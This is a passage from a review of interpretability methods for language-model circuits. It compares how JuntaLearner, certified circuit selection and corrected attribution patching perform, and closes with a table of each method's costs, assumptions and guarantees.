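Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). "Kill" is the effect of patching the circuit divided by the effect of patching all candidate heads. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives averages over tasks and circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits. Higher scores are better.

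| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single noising effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching applied to edges | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, another learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was only about 0.01 better than ranking heads by their exact single effects. The larger gains in the first row are partly due to choosing the best of many settings after scoring them. Accounting for sets therefore made little difference to the average quality of the ranking, although JuntaLearner beat every baseline on all three measures in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model. It was also faster than exact patching on that model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task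 instead of 97. On the two smaller models, it was 2 to 8 times slower.

Pinning contributed little to these results. The default settings for all three models pin nothing, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered kill and faithfulness. One possible reason is that pinning hides heads that act through later heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Shrinking the sets during training improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single components throughout.

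Every set that a search of this kind tests gives a lower bound on the largest effect any set can have. A researcher could therefore use the search to look for counterexamples to a claim that no ten components outside a circuit can change the output by more than a certain amount. The search cannot prove an upper bound, because it may miss the set with the largest effect.

### Guarantees about selection and single effects

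Some guarantees in this literature concern quantities other than a circuit's behaviour, although their names suggest otherwise. Small changes to a dataset can change which circuit an algorithm finds. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running the algorithm on many random subsamples of the data and recording how often it selects each component. They certify a component as included if it is in the circuit more often than a threshold τ, and as excluded if it is absent more often than τ. Otherwise they make no decision and leave it out.

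If each example has a probability p_del of deletion from a subsample, the certified decisions are stable under any combination of up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del), rounded down,

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. For instance, τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9 give r = 4. The guarantee holds with a confidence level that the researcher chooses. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones with equal or better accuracy.

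Stable selection does not limit the joint effect of the components left out of the circuit. For example, an algorithm that keeps only components with large individual effects would discard both inputs of an OR gate on every subsample, and the method would certify both as excluded. Anani and colleagues contrast their work with that of Hadad and colleagues, who certify that a fixed circuit remains faithful when the input changes slightly. This guarantee constrains a joint effect, but only for one set of removed components and a limited range of inputs.

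*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* notes that accurate estimates of single-component effects do not imply that a circuit is faithful under joint intervention on its components. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting the estimates reduced their average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts in two Qwen models, the correction reduced the error of attribution patching by 75% to 79%.

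### Costs, assumptions and guarantees

The table compares these methods. Costs are for one behaviour, and "runs" means runs of the model with an intervention.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset sampling, Kramár and colleagues | Many runs, each informative about all components | Effects are roughly additive | Upper confidence bound on single effects outside a shortlist |
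| Sampled Banzhaf or Shapley values | Many runs | None about interactions | Average marginal effects, with sampling error |
| Testing 300 random sets | 300 runs per prompt | The sets come from the distribution of interest | With no failures, at most about 1% of sets break the threshold (95% confidence) |
| Fitted group interactions, Erramilli | 239 sets in the IOI test | The chosen terms are sufficient | Average error on similar unseen sets |
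| Boosted trees, Butler and colleagues | Often thousands of runs | Interactions are few and hierarchical | Average error on similar unseen sets |
| JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues | A training budget that does not grow with the number of components | Gradients lead to sets with large effects | Lower bound on the largest joint effect |
| Certified selection, Anani and colleagues | Many repetitions of a circuit search | The search ignores the order of examples | Stable selection under a limited number of dataset changes |
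| Corrected attribution patching | Gradients and a few exact patches | Errors are similar across components or prompts | More accurate single effects |
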